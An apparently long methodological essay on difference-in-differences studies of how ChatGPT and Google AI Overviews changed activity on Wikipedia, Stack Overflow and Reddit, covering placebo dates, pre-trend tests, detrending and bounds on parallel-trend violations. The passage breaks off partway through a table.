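A government can change access for everyone in a country at once, so individuals don't choose the timing. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy at the end of March 2023 in response to an order from the country's data-protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later. A researcher could compare Italian Wikipedia with editions whose readers kept their access. If ChatGPT was replacing visits, Italian readership should have risen relative to the others in April and fallen back in May. A study of countries where OpenAI never offered ChatGPT, such as Reeves and colleagues' comparison of language editions, can't check for such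 a reversal.

The expected change is small, though. If 5% of Italian readers were using ChatGPT and each had halved their visits to Wikipedia, the block would have raised total visits by less than 3%. Easter also fell in April, and some users would have got around the block with a VPN. Four weeks of data on a whole encyclopedia could easily miss an effect of this size. An effect would be easier to detect on a forum for programmers, where more people had adopted ChatGPT early.

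### A randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided self-selection by assigning access at random. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat that part of the experiment as exploratory.

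AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites on average, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overview was hidden. People made no such click in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% of those where it was hidden. In searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. More than 95% of participants either noticed no change to the search page or weren't sure.

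This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between languages or adopters. But a 38% fall in clicks doesn't mean that websites lose 38% of their traffic, because most searches had no overview. If clicks stay at 0.63 in the 58% of searches without one, AI Overviews reduce the average across all searches from 0.62 to 0.53, a fall of about 16%. A site that people also reach through bookmarks, apps or links loses an even smaller share of its total visits.

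The same arithmetic largely reconciles the experiment with the Wikipedia estimate. If Americans supply 40% of the English edition's search referrals and 90% of those come from Google, a 16% fall in Americans' clicks from Google would reduce the edition's search referrals by just under 6%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a fall of about 5%. The match is partly luck, because their data are from 2024 and Agarwal and Sen expect that the share of searches with AI Overviews has been growing.

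How much a site loses also depends on what people were searching for. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but on only 13.7% of trending searches in March and April 2026. A site that answers common questions is therefore more exposed than one that covers the day's news. In the experiment, the lost clicks came mainly from the top three results, and only when the overview was above them. Wikipedia is vulnerable to this loss because it often ranks near the top, although links inside the overviews may send some readers back. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities gained comments after exposure to AI Overviews, and suggest that Google's frequent links to Reddit may be the reason.

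Two weeks is also too short for habits to change much. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how many searches the two groups made, but all participants had access to AI Overviews before the experiment. People who had started asking Google more questions because it answered them directly would probably have kept doing so for two weeks after the answers disappeared. The extra searches and any clicks from them would then appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's eight months of data after the launch include such changes in habit, along with everything else that changed for English-language readers in 2024.

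## The case that earlier drift explains the estimates

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that different kinds of online community drift apart every year, so a researcher can easily find an effect of ChatGPT where there is none. On Reddit before the launch, they found that, relative to hobby communities, emotional-support communities gained 11% in posts in an average year and communities for idle curiosity lost 18%. A researcher who compared curiosity communities with support communities over such a year would have found a fall of 26%, about as large as the biggest falls published for Stack Overflow. Reversing the comparison would have given a rise of 35%.

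Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that in a study without a comparison group from the same months, drift alone could have produced any of the published estimates, in either direction. They propose comparing communities with others on the same platform that AI is unlikely to replace, over the same months, and then repeating the analysis at dates before ChatGPT existed.

### Hobby communities as the comparison group

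Ibrahim and Zaki compare 26 informational, 29 support and 6 curiosity communities with 90 hobby communities of similar sizes. They sorted the communities before calculating any outcomes, so a loss of posts couldn't lead them to label a community informational. They also required at least 50 posts in nine months out of ten before the launch, since gaining or losing a few posts can look like a large change in a tiny community.

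The estimates come from the standard regression, with community and month fixed effects, on the logarithm of one plus the number of monthly posts. Each of the three groups has its own coefficient, which measures in log points how much the group changed relative to the hobby communities. For example, a coefficient of −0.202 is a fall of 18.3%.

Ibrahim and Zaki compare December 2021 to May 2022 with December 2022 to May 2023 and leave out the months in between. Matching the calendar months matters most for the support communities. Informational and hobby communities have almost the same seasonal pattern, so the main estimate would have changed little without the matching.

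The study used two short periods close together because of drift. In data from before the launch, changes varied more between communities when the periods were further apart. The standard deviation rose from 0.310 log points for periods three months apart to 0.349 for periods 24 months apart. Random monthly noise would not grow with the gap between periods, so the communities must have been moving slowly in different directions. A longer study would have included more of that movement.

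### Sixty-six launches that never happened

Researchers have long tested difference-in-differences by applying it to invented events. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) made up state laws at random and estimated their effects on American women's wages. With conventional standard errors, they found an effect significant at the 5% level for up to 45% of the invented laws.

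Ibrahim and Zaki reran their regression at 66 placebo dates, one for each month from January 2017 to June 2022. For the December 2019 placebo, for example, they compared December 2019 to May 2020 with the same six months a year earlier. ChatGPT can't have affected these comparisons, so the average estimate shows how fast each group was already changing relative to the hobby communities.

| Group | Estimate at the real launch | Mean of 66 placebo estimates | Range of placebo estimates |
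|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |

Bertrand and colleagues suggest judging a real estimate against the spread of placebo estimates. Ibrahim and Zaki don't use the spread as a standard error, because their 66 estimates are far from independent. Placebo launch dates a month apart share ten of their twelve months of data, so one unusual spring affects many consecutive estimates. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) warns that small samples are arguably a worse problem for placebo dates than for placebo units, because usually only a narrow range of dates is reasonable.

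The overlap doesn't bias the mean, but the mean contains less information than 66 independent estimates would provide. For the five December dates, which use the same calendar months as the real launch, each date's "after" period is the next date's "before" period. Averaging the five estimates therefore cancels out the years in the middle and leaves the total change from 2016–17 to 2021–22, divided by five. The December mean for informational communities is +0.011, so they gained only about 6% on hobby communities in five years. They could still have gained or lost much more than that in a single year, and the placebo estimates range from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10%.

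### The curiosity communities

If ChatGPT replaced any questions on Reddit, it most likely replaced those in the curiosity communities. People ask for simple explanations in r/explainlikeimfive, and in r/tipofmytongue they describe a half-remembered film or song for others to name. The launch estimate, an 18.3% fall in posts (p = 0.002), seems to confirm this. A p-value based on six communities may be unreliable, but a bootstrap method suited to small numbers still gives 0.01.

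The estimate is also negative at all 66 placebo dates, with a mean fall of 17.9%. Curiosity communities had been losing almost a fifth of their posts every year relative to hobby communities, and the year of the launch was no different. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that people may have been taking these questions to search engines long before ChatGPT.

The regression gave a misleading fall of 18% even though the hobby communities used for comparison were on the same platform, over the same months, and less exposed to AI. Testing placebo dates revealed the error, so a researcher who adopts only the comparison group could still mistake drift for an effect.

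ChatGPT may still have affected these communities despite the close match. Ibrahim and Zaki could have detected a departure from the trend only if it was about 0.090 log points or more, so they could have missed an extra loss of several per cent.

The support communities fit the sceptical argument less well. Ibrahim and Zaki write that every estimate matches its earlier trend, but these communities went from an average gain of 0.104 to a change of −0.018. Subtracting the earlier average, as in the curiosity case, would imply that ChatGPT reduced their posts by 11.5%. That would fit a theory Ibrahim and Zaki discuss, that people confide more easily in a machine because it doesn't judge them.

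The earlier gains may instead have been a recovery that had already ended. Their chart shows that support communities fell behind in 2020 and had caught up by late 2021, a year before the launch. The launch estimate is also well within the range of the placebo estimates. Average drift is a poor guide to what these communities would have done next.

### How large a fall the study rules out

For informational communities, the estimate is a rise of 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to +0.135 log points. The interval includes zero but excludes any fall greater than 3.4%, which rules out the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn found on Reddit but not the 2.6% fall that Xue and colleagues first reported for Stack Overflow.

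This limit is much tighter than Ibrahim and Zaki had expected. They calculated beforehand that the smallest fall the study could reliably detect was about 14%, meaning that a true fall of that size would give a significant result four times out of five. The limit is tight partly because the estimate happened to be positive. With a standard error of 0.043, the interval reaches 0.084 below the estimate. If the estimate had been zero, the study would have excluded only falls greater than 8.1%.

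The estimate also varies between parts of the sample. Ibrahim and Zaki explored 40% of the communities first and held back the other 60% as a check. The estimate is a rise of 0.084 log points in the held-back communities and a change of −0.003 in the others. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.075, so it is compatible with a fall of up to 14%.

An average over 26 communities can hide large losses in a few of them. Three of the informational communities are about programming: r/AskProgramming, r/learnprogramming and r/learnpython. If each had lost 25% of its posts to ChatGPT and the other 23 had lost none, the average effect would be −0.033 log points, just inside the interval. The study therefore can't rule out that Reddit's programming communities lost as much as Stack Overflow did. However, Burtch and colleagues found no decline in programming communities on Reddit.

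### Two to three years after the launch

The main comparison ends in May 2023, early in chatbot adoption, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025. Posts in informational communities rose by 0.218 log points, or 24%, relative to hobby communities. They don't interpret this as an effect of ChatGPT. Google's licensing deal with Reddit and its launch of AI Overviews changed how people reached the site during the later period, and machines wrote some of the later posts. They also have only one placebo comparison of this length, which gives a rise of 0.092 log points. Subtracting that leaves 0.126, or 13%.

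They argue that a large loss would nevertheless be hard to hide. If ChatGPT had reduced informational posts by 8.3%, other causes would have had to raise them by about a third to produce the observed 24% increase. If it had reduced them by 25%, the other causes would have had to raise them by about two-thirds. These figures assume that the 24% is accurate. If the increase was 13%, other causes could have hidden the smaller loss by raising posts by about a quarter. The original estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval that almost reaches zero.

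Past drift becomes an unreliable guide to later changes over longer periods. For example, posts in the curiosity communities fell by 0.251 log points in this comparison, but by 0.561 in the placebo comparison. Subtracting the placebo estimate would imply that ChatGPT raised curiosity posts by 36%, which is hard to believe.

For the effect of AI Overviews, Ibrahim and Zaki rely on *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), which used a different comparison group within Reddit, the communities labelled "not safe for work". Google's rules keep these communities out of AI Overviews, although ordinary search still lists them. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in other communities rose 12.0% relative to this group. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in posts.

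Using Google's rule to choose a comparison group is less subjective than judging which posts AI can replace. But the sceptical argument applies here too, because the two kinds of community might drift apart by 12% in an ordinary year. The data begin in January 2024, too late to check this with a placebo comparison of the same months in earlier years.

### If hobby communities lost posts too

Some hobby communities also get questions that a chatbot can answer. On r/suggestmeabook, for example, people ask what to read next. Any posts these communities lost to ChatGPT make the estimate for informational communities too high.

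A small loss among hobby communities would change one of the study's conclusions. If ChatGPT reduced their posts by about 5%, the interval would no longer exclude an 8.3% fall in informational communities. For the interval to include a 25% fall, ChatGPT would have had to reduce hobby posts by about 22%, which is implausible because most hobby posts are projects, photos and conversation.

### Which published estimates the argument reaches

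The argument applies most directly to other studies of Reddit. Gao and Hahn's year-on-year estimate includes any drift during that year. Ibrahim and Zaki's placebo estimates measure each group's change relative to hobby communities, so they don't reproduce this design exactly. But support and curiosity communities moved apart by 0.30 log points a year on average, so at least one of the two must have changed by 0.15 or more. A year-on-year comparison of that group would have shown a false effect of at least 14%.

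Drift is therefore a credible explanation for Gao and Hahn's result, but Ibrahim and Zaki did not confirm it by rerunning the analysis on the same 17 communities. Gao and Hahn also studied relationship advice communities, which Ibrahim and Zaki place in the support group. The 3.4% limit doesn't apply to those communities.

Drift could also have hidden a real loss in the Reddit communities that Burtch and colleagues studied. Their design removes a steady trend, so drift could have hidden a loss only if the communities were growing faster in the winter of the launch than a year earlier. The wide range of placebo estimates for informational communities shows that such changes in growth occur.

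Koonchanok did allow for earlier drift in the SAT community. Requests for explanations were already falling by 1.7% a month, or about 18% a year, before ChatGPT's launch, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have mistaken an existing decline for an effect of ChatGPT. Requests for advice on test strategy went from falling to rising after the launch, as their monthly growth rate increased by more than four percentage points. Koonchanok suggests that students may have begun to seek more help with planning. Another possible explanation is the SAT's move from paper to computer, which began outside the United States in spring 2023.

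The argument applies to Stack Overflow only by analogy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four forums that they chose because ChatGPT was less available or less useful to the people there. Ibrahim and Zaki are therefore unfair to say that no earlier study used a concurrent comparison group that AI could not easily replace. Their better objection is that the estimate includes the effects of anything that affected only Stack Overflow.

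Stack Overflow's posts fell by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2022, and the midpoints of the periods before and after the launch are about 36 weeks apart. If the other forums had held steady, this earlier decline alone would have produced a fall of about 7%, roughly half of the estimated 15%. But the result also holds when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allow each site its own trend. Weekly posts fell by about 20,000 in the six months after the launch, which would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. Curiosity communities on Reddit show no such break. Steady drift therefore explains Stack Overflow's losses poorly.

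Ibrahim and Zaki say in their introduction that drift alone is enough to explain why the published estimates disagree, but in their discussion they attribute the contrast with Stack Overflow to differences between the platforms. Stack Overflow has stricter rules about what people may ask, so someone with a borderline question has more reason to take it to a chatbot.

Studies that compare groups within question-and-answer sites could be more vulnerable to drift. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, Quinn and Gutt (2025) attribute a fall in questions on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, mainly to casual users, whose questions fell by about 18.2%. If casual users were already leaving faster than committed ones, some of the difference between the two groups began before ChatGPT's release. Liu found such drift on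 the network's code-heavy sites, where a borderline change in answer length after the launch continued a trend that began in 2019. A placebo test detected the trend.

The Wikipedia study by Lyu and colleagues also compares two kinds of content on one site, articles that are similar to ChatGPT's output and articles that are not. The similar articles might have fallen behind the others even if ChatGPT had never launched. Researchers could test this by running the same regression at pretend launch dates in 2018 and 2019, using articles that were new at the time.

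## What tests of earlier trends can and cannot show

In Lyu and colleagues' chart of the months before the release, similar and dissimilar Wikipedia articles evolve alike, which they say strengthens their confidence in parallel trends. Most difference-in-differences studies include a chart like this. But the parallel trends assumption concerns the months after the release. According to the documentation for did, a software package for difference-in-differences, the assumption can hold in earlier periods and fail in later ones, or the reverse.

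A flat line before the release is still some evidence, because groups that responded alike to two years of news, holidays and search-engine changes would probably have responded alike to the next few months of them. The larger the trend that noise in the data could hide, the weaker this evidence is.

### Trends that the usual test misses

Researchers usually check whether any estimate from before the release differs significantly from zero. Roth (2022) warns in *Pretest with Caution* that this test may have low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real trend, and that relying on it can worsen bias in the estimated effect.

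Roth tested how much this matters in practice by running simulations with the number of periods and amount of noise from 12 studies in leading economics journals. In the simulations, the two groups drifted apart at a constant rate. When the drift was fast enough for the test to detect it half the time, a 95% confidence interval contained the true average effect only 24% of the time in the worst case. When the test could detect the drift 80% of the time, the interval missed the true effect more than half the time in 10 of the 12 studies.

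With one period on each side of the reference month, a straight-line drift moves the earlier and later estimates equally far from zero, in opposite directions. If both estimates are equally noisy, a drift that the test of earlier trends misses half the time will also produce a false "significant" effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Extra periods after the release make this worse because the drift continues to build up, but extra periods before it make the drift easier to detect.

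Keeping only the results that pass a test of earlier trends can increase the bias, because every point in the plot is measured against the same reference month. Suppose the gap between two groups falls by 10 views a month and ChatGPT has no effect. The point one month before the reference month should be +10, and the point one month after it should be −10. If the gap in the reference month happens to be 8 views too high, the points become +2 and −18, so the earlier trend almost disappears and the false effect nearly doubles.

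In Roth's simulations of drifts that the test detects half the time, passing the test made the bias in the average effect larger for 10 of the 12 studies. The median increase was about 12%, and the largest was 48%. Journals still have a reason to consider earlier trends, because rejecting studies with visible trends also removes some of the most biased ones. The net effect on the published literature could go either way, and this screening helps least when the tests are weak.

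Roth's calculations assume the trend is a straight line. A trend that gets steeper is harder to detect because it is small before the release and large afterwards. None of the 12 studies reported how large a trend its data could rule out, although readers need that figure most.

### The drift that would produce an estimate

The size of the bias from a steady drift is simple to calculate. The average of a straight line over any period equals its value at the midpoint, so

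$$\text{bias} = \text{drift per month} \times \text{months between the two midpoints}.$$

In the Wikipedia study by Lyu and colleagues, the midpoints are 12 months apart and the estimate is −29,013 views, which is a drop of about 2,418 for each month between them. If monthly views of similar articles were already falling by about 2,400 per article each month relative to dissimilar ones, that trend would produce the whole estimate. The same calculation works for the other studies.

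| Estimate | Months between midpoints | Relative decline that would produce all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, similar against dissimilar articles | 12 | 2,400 views per article each month |
| Stack Overflow posts, journal version | About 8.4 | 1.9% a month |
| AI Overviews, English against German | 6.5 | 0.9% a month |
| AI Overviews, English against French | 6.5 | 0.8% a month |

Before ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's posts were falling at only about half the rate of 1.9% a month, but the Wikipedia study provides weaker evidence about earlier trends. Its chart plots the two groups separately, and Lyu and colleagues don't estimate how fast the gap between them was changing. The published standard error of 6,904 can be used to calculate roughly how precise such an estimate could have been. If each month's noise is independent and each month supplies the same number of articles, the gap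 in any single month has a standard error of about 16,900 views. The slope of a line fitted to the 12 earlier months would then have a standard error of about 1,400 views a month.

Even if that line were perfectly flat, its 95% confidence interval would run from −2,800 to +2,800, which includes the drift of −2,400. A conventional test would detect a true drift of that size only about 40% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because the published standard error is probably too small. The chart therefore neither shows nor rules out a drift large enough to explain the whole result. A drift in the opposite direction would mean the true loss was larger than the estimate.

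With 24 earlier months of data instead of 12, the standard error of the slope would fall to about 500, and a flat line would rule out a drift of 2,400. The researchers' list of popular pages goes back to 2015, so they could run this check. But older data are less useful if the groups only recently began to respond to different things, and the data for 2020 and 2021 include the pandemic.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the trend before the launch in their study of AI Overviews. English search referrals fell by an estimated 0.14% a month relative to German ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8% to +0.5%. This narrowly excludes the 0.9% monthly decline that would account for the estimated effect of AI Overviews. Relative to French, the interval runs from −1.2% to +1.8%, which includes the 0.8% monthly decline that would account for the effect estimated in that comparison.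 Neither interval is very reliable, because the standard errors rest on only five months.

They also tried a placebo launch in March 2024 and found no significant effect. But the midpoints of the before and after periods in that test are only 2.5 months apart, compared with 6.5 in the real one. A steady drift large enough to explain the whole French estimate of −0.049 log points would shift the placebo estimate by only −0.019, about the size of its standard error. Ibrahim and Zaki's 66 placebo dates avoid this problem because the comparison at each date covers the same length of time as the real one.

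### Subtracting the trend

Researchers who suspect a steady drift often try to remove it by giving each group its own straight-line trend, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did in their 2023 preprint. This removes all the bias in the formula above if the drift is a straight line.

Adjusting for a straight-line earlier trend fails if the decline was already speeding up. Suppose a site falls behind its comparison group by 2 points, then 4, then 6 in the three years before ChatGPT's release. The total gap starts at 0 and reaches 2, 6 and 12 at the end of each year. A line fitted to those four values predicts a gap of 15 a year after the release. If the yearly loss keeps growing, to 8 points, the gap will be 20, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the extra 5 points to ChatGPT.

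Stack Overflow's decline had a mild version of this problem. Its weekly posts fell by about 7,000 a year, which was roughly 6% of the 110,000 weekly posts in 2016 but more than 10% of the weekly posts in 2022. The preprint's regression works with proportional changes, so this steady loss looks like an accelerating decline. If weekly posts had fallen by exactly 7,000 a year and nothing else had changed, the regression would have overstated the effect by only a little over one percentage point, compared with the 15.6% it reported.

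A trend line can also absorb part of the real effect. The preprint fitted its lines to the whole period, including the months after the launch. If ChatGPT's effect grows gradually, the later observations tilt the line downwards, and the regression counts some of the effect as trend. The table shows how much of the average effect would remain if there were no earlier drift and the effect grew by the same amount every week or month.

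| Data used to fit the trend | Share of the average effect that remains |
|---|---|
| 204 weeks before and 26 after, as in the Stack Overflow preprint | 98% |
| 48 weeks before and 25 after, as in the journal version's main period | 65% |
| 12 months before and 12 after, as in the Wikipedia study | 8% |

Adding separate trends to the Wikipedia regression would be a poor test, because they would remove nearly all of a gradual effect and leave an estimate close to zero. The preprint avoids this problem because its data cover a long period before the release.

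The alternative is to fit the line only to the months before the release and extend it. The effect then can't change the slope, but any error in the slope makes the extended line less accurate the further it runs past the release. In the Wikipedia study, this would raise the standard error from about 6,900 views to 18,300. Even if the earlier trend were flat, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 65,000 views to a gain of 7,000.

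Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan extended trend lines in this way, and their results show the risk of relying on short histories. With this adjustment, English referrals fall by 5.0% relative to German, close to the main estimate of 5.45%. Relative to French they fall by 11.0%, more than twice the main estimate of 4.82%, because English had been gaining on French before the launch. They argue that this earlier gain makes their main French estimate a lower bound, but that is true only if English would have kept gaining for another eight months. The German and French estimates are close without the adjustment but far apart with it, so at least one of the trend lines is probably a poor estimate of what would have happened without the launch.

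Ibrahim and Zaki considered subtracting trends but decided against it because of the risk of extrapolating. They also note that detrending mechanically pushes the average placebo estimate towards zero, so a good placebo result afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Bounding the violation

The parallel trends assumption is that, without the event, the gap between the treated and comparison groups would have stayed constant. Detrending assumes that the gap would have kept changing exactly as it did before. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) limits how much the change in the gap after the event, had the event not happened, could differ from the change before it, and works out which effects are possible within that limit.

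Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have existed between the groups in period $t$ without the release, measured relative to the last period before it, which is period 0. One of the limits that Rambachan and Roth propose is

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \;\le\; \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0.$$

In each period after the release, the gap can change by at most $\bar{M}$ times its largest change between consecutive periods before the release. With $\bar{M} = 0$, this is parallel trends. With $\bar{M} = 1$, the gap could change in every later period by as much as its largest change before the release.

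Suppose an event-study plot has points at +10, +4 and 0 views before the release and at −30, −40 and −50 after it. The average effect appears to be −40 views. The largest change before the release was 6 views, from +10 to +4.

| $\bar{M}$ | Largest possible drift after 1, 2 and 3 months | Possible average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −40 |
| 1 | 6, 12, 18 | −52 to −28 |
| 2 | 12, 24, 36 | −64 to −16 |

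The range first includes zero when $\bar{M}$ is about 3.3, which Rambachan and Roth call the breakdown value. The example ignores statistical noise, but their method widens the range to allow for it, including uncertainty about the earlier trend. A researcher therefore doesn't first have to decide whether the earlier trend is zero.

Conclusions about later periods are more fragile because the possible drift accumulates. Rambachan and Roth reanalysed a study of a 2009 tax cut for French restaurants. With $\bar{M} = 1$, the confidence interval for the effect on profits in the first year was 0.07 to 0.31 log points, and the breakdown value was about 2. For the average effect over four years, the interval included zero at $\bar{M} = 1$.

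They also propose a limit for trends that change smoothly. It restricts how much the slope can change from one period to the next:

$$|(\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t) - (\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})| \;\le\; M.$$

With $M = 0$, the drift must be a straight line, which is the assumption behind detrending. The World Bank blog Development Impact calls this "a very strong assumption", particularly with few earlier periods. Larger values of $M$ allow the slope to change. The limit based on $M$ suits a long, gradual decline like Stack Overflow's, while the limit based on $\bar{M}$ suits groups that diverge because of irregular shocks, such as Wikipedia articles tied to the news.

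### How robust the AI Overviews estimate is

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the $\bar{M}$ limit to their average for May to December 2024. The confidence interval stays below zero up to $\bar{M} = 0.40$ with German as the comparison and 0.35 with French. It includes zero at $\bar{M} = 1$, the value that Rambachan and Roth suggest as a natural benchmark when the numbers of periods before and after are similar.

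They describe this as considerable robustness, since the gap could move by that much in each of eight months. A multiple of 0.40 allows a total drift by December of 3.2 times the largest monthly change before the launch, and an average drift over the eight months of 1.8 times that change. With $\bar{M} = 1$, these figures would be 8 and 4.5, a severe test for a gap that had mostly moved up and down. The German comparison fits that description better than the French one, where English had been gaining steadily.

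The benchmark is weak because five months contain only four month-to-month changes, all between December and April. None of them would reveal a difference in how English and German readers use Wikipedia over the summer. The estimate holds under moderate versions of the irregular movements seen that winter and spring, but the test does little to rule out a seasonal difference. Comparing the period from May to December 2023 with the preceding five months would be a more direct check.

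The same method would give a very wide interval for the monthly Wikipedia data of Lyu and colleagues. Noise alone would typically change the gap by about 24,000 views from one month to the next. If the gap could drift by that much every month for a year, the average bias could reach 156,000 views, more than five times the estimate. Using longer periods, such as quarters, would reduce the noise but require more years of data.

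### Choosing a check and reporting it

*In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) warns that recent criticism may lead researchers to abandon tests of earlier trends. Mikhaeil and Harshaw object that Rambachan and Roth's bounds assume earlier violations are always a guide to later ones. If two groups were moving very differently before an event, it may be better to conclude that they are not comparable than to report a wide interval.

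Mikhaeil and Harshaw propose setting an acceptable level of violation of parallel trends in advance and testing whether the earlier violation was below it. If it was, the researcher assumes that the later violation was no worse and reports a wider confidence interval, designed to remain valid after the test. Otherwise, the researcher reports no estimate of the effect. They applied this method to a reform of local government in Vietnam. Two of the three outcomes passed the test, and they gave no estimate for the third, which was whether a district had an agricultural centre.

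This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since noisy data no longer make a study look better. How much drift to accept is a judgement, but the midpoint formula can guide it. If Lyu and colleagues wanted drift to account for no more than a quarter of their estimate, they would need to rule out drift above about 600 views a month. With data as noisy as theirs, that would take almost three years of data from before the launch, even if the fitted trend were flat.

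The right check depends on how a researcher thinks the groups might have diverged.

| Possible divergence | Most useful check |
|---|---|
| Steady drift | A confidence interval for the earlier drift, multiplied by the distance between midpoints |
| Drift that slowly speeds up or slows down | The limit on changes in slope, with a long history |
| A seasonal difference | Placebo dates in the same calendar months of earlier years |
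| Irregular shocks of a familiar size | The $\bar{M}$ limit and its breakdown value |
| A new event around the launch | None of these; it requires evidence about the event |

A study should report how much drift would account for its whole estimate, and the range of drifts consistent with its pre-release data. It should give the estimate with and without a trend adjustment, and state which months determine the trend. If it reports a breakdown value, it should also state the number of periods before and after the release and the total drift that value permits. Researchers can calculate all of this from data they already have, and readers could then judge how much drift a flat pre-release trend rules out.

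## Other events, spillovers and changes in what is counted

Two groups can move in parallel for years and then separate around an AI release for some other reason. In log points, and leaving chance aside, a difference-in-differences estimate is the sum of three gaps:

$$\hat\beta = (\tau_T - \tau_C) + (s_T - s_C) + (c_T - c_C)$$

The subscripts stand for the treated and comparison groups. For each group, $\tau$ is the effect of the release, $s$ is the effect of everything else that changed people's activity, and $c$ is the effect of changes in how the activity is counted.

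If Christmas reduces posting by 10% in both groups, $s_T$ equals $s_C$ and the holiday drops out. An event biases the estimate only if it affects the groups differently, and the size of the bias depends on timing. If the event moves the gap between the groups by $d$ while it lasts, then

$$\text{bias} = d \times (\text{share of the after-period it covers} - \text{share of the before-period it covers}).$$

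### Events around Stack Overflow's decline

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 affected Russian Stack Overflow more than the other sites in the study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, so comparing the sites doesn't cancel out its effect. But the war began about eight weeks into the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so it covers five-sixths of the before-period and all of the after-period. If it permanently cut posting on the Russian site by 20%, the site's average would have fallen by 0.037 log points between the two periods. The site makes up a quarter of the comparison group, so the estimated loss of 0.163 on Stack Overflow would be too small by about 0.009. If the 20% drop instead lasted 12 weeks, the estimated loss would be too large by 0.014.

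Layoffs in the technology industry are a more plausible alternative explanation. They probably affected Stack Overflow's users more than programmers in Russia and China or mathematicians. Microsoft and Google together announced 22,000 job cuts in January 2023, about when the estimated decline began.

The 22,000 job losses also seem too few to explain the drop on Stack Overflow, which lost about 20,000 posts a week in the six months after the launch. Nearly everyone who lost a job would have had to be writing a post every week and then stop. Even with ten times as many job losses across the industry, each person would have had to be writing one every 11 weeks. The average programmer posts far less often, since tens of millions of programmers produced only 60,000 posts a week. Layoffs might even have increased posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research in which unemployment increased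 contributions to digital public goods. Reddit's programming communities also showed no matching decline.

The effects of other chatbots are harder to rule out. Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Both appealed to the same people for the same reasons as ChatGPT, so no comparison between sites can separate their effects from ChatGPT's. From that spring on, the estimates measure the effect of chatbots in general.

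### Consequences of the release

Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow banned posts written by it. The ban was a consequence of the release, so any part of the decline that the ban caused belongs in an estimate of how the release changed the number of public posts, but not in an estimate of how many people took their questions to a chatbot.

The ban probably had little effect on either number. Deleting chatbot posts doesn't push the count below what it would have been without ChatGPT, because those posts wouldn't have existed. The ban lowers the count below that level only if moderators removed human posts by mistake or drove people away. Chatbot posts that escaped the ban raise the count, which makes the loss of human posts look smaller than it was, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out.

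In June 2023 many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike because the company had restricted their power to remove posts they suspected of being AI-written. The study's data end in May, so the strike can't have affected its estimates. But the strike makes the raw counts for that summer harder to interpret, since fewer people were deleting poor posts and some regular contributors had stopped work.

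The release also gave programmers new things to ask about. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards, seem to have increased afterward, although the change is not statistically significant. An estimate based on total posts subtracts any such gains from the losses.

### Events on Reddit

In June 2023 many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest the company's new charges for access to its data. Ibrahim and Zaki show that the protest affected some communities more than others. Posts in informational communities, relative to hobby communities, jumped to 0.34 log points (about 40%) above their level before ChatGPT, even though the need for advice had not suddenly grown.

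Their main comparison ends in May 2023 and their longer one skips the rest of that year, so neither includes the protest. Comparing the full year after the launch with the year before would have included three months of it. If the gap had stayed at 0.34 throughout those months, it would have added 0.085 log points to the estimate, almost exactly cancelling the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported.

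The same gap rose to 0.36 in early 2024. Google made a deal to license Reddit's content on 22 February and changed its search rankings on 5 March. Zhang and colleagues write that both made Reddit more visible in search results. This could easily have increased informational posts more than hobby posts, because people are more likely to search for a legal question than for someone else's knitting project.

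Zhang and colleagues tested these dates as placebos in their study of AI Overviews, which compares ordinary communities with those labelled "not safe for work". They compared the 30 days before and after each event and found no significant divergence in comments between the two groups. For the licensing deal, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.1 comments per community per day to a gain of 1.9, on a base of about 105. This rules out a large immediate jump, but not a gradual increase. The 30 days after the deal also include the ranking change.

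### AI Overviews and Reddit comments

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024 and in six more countries on 15 August. Zhang and colleagues use the August date and follow 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025.

| Average daily comments per community | Before 15 August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
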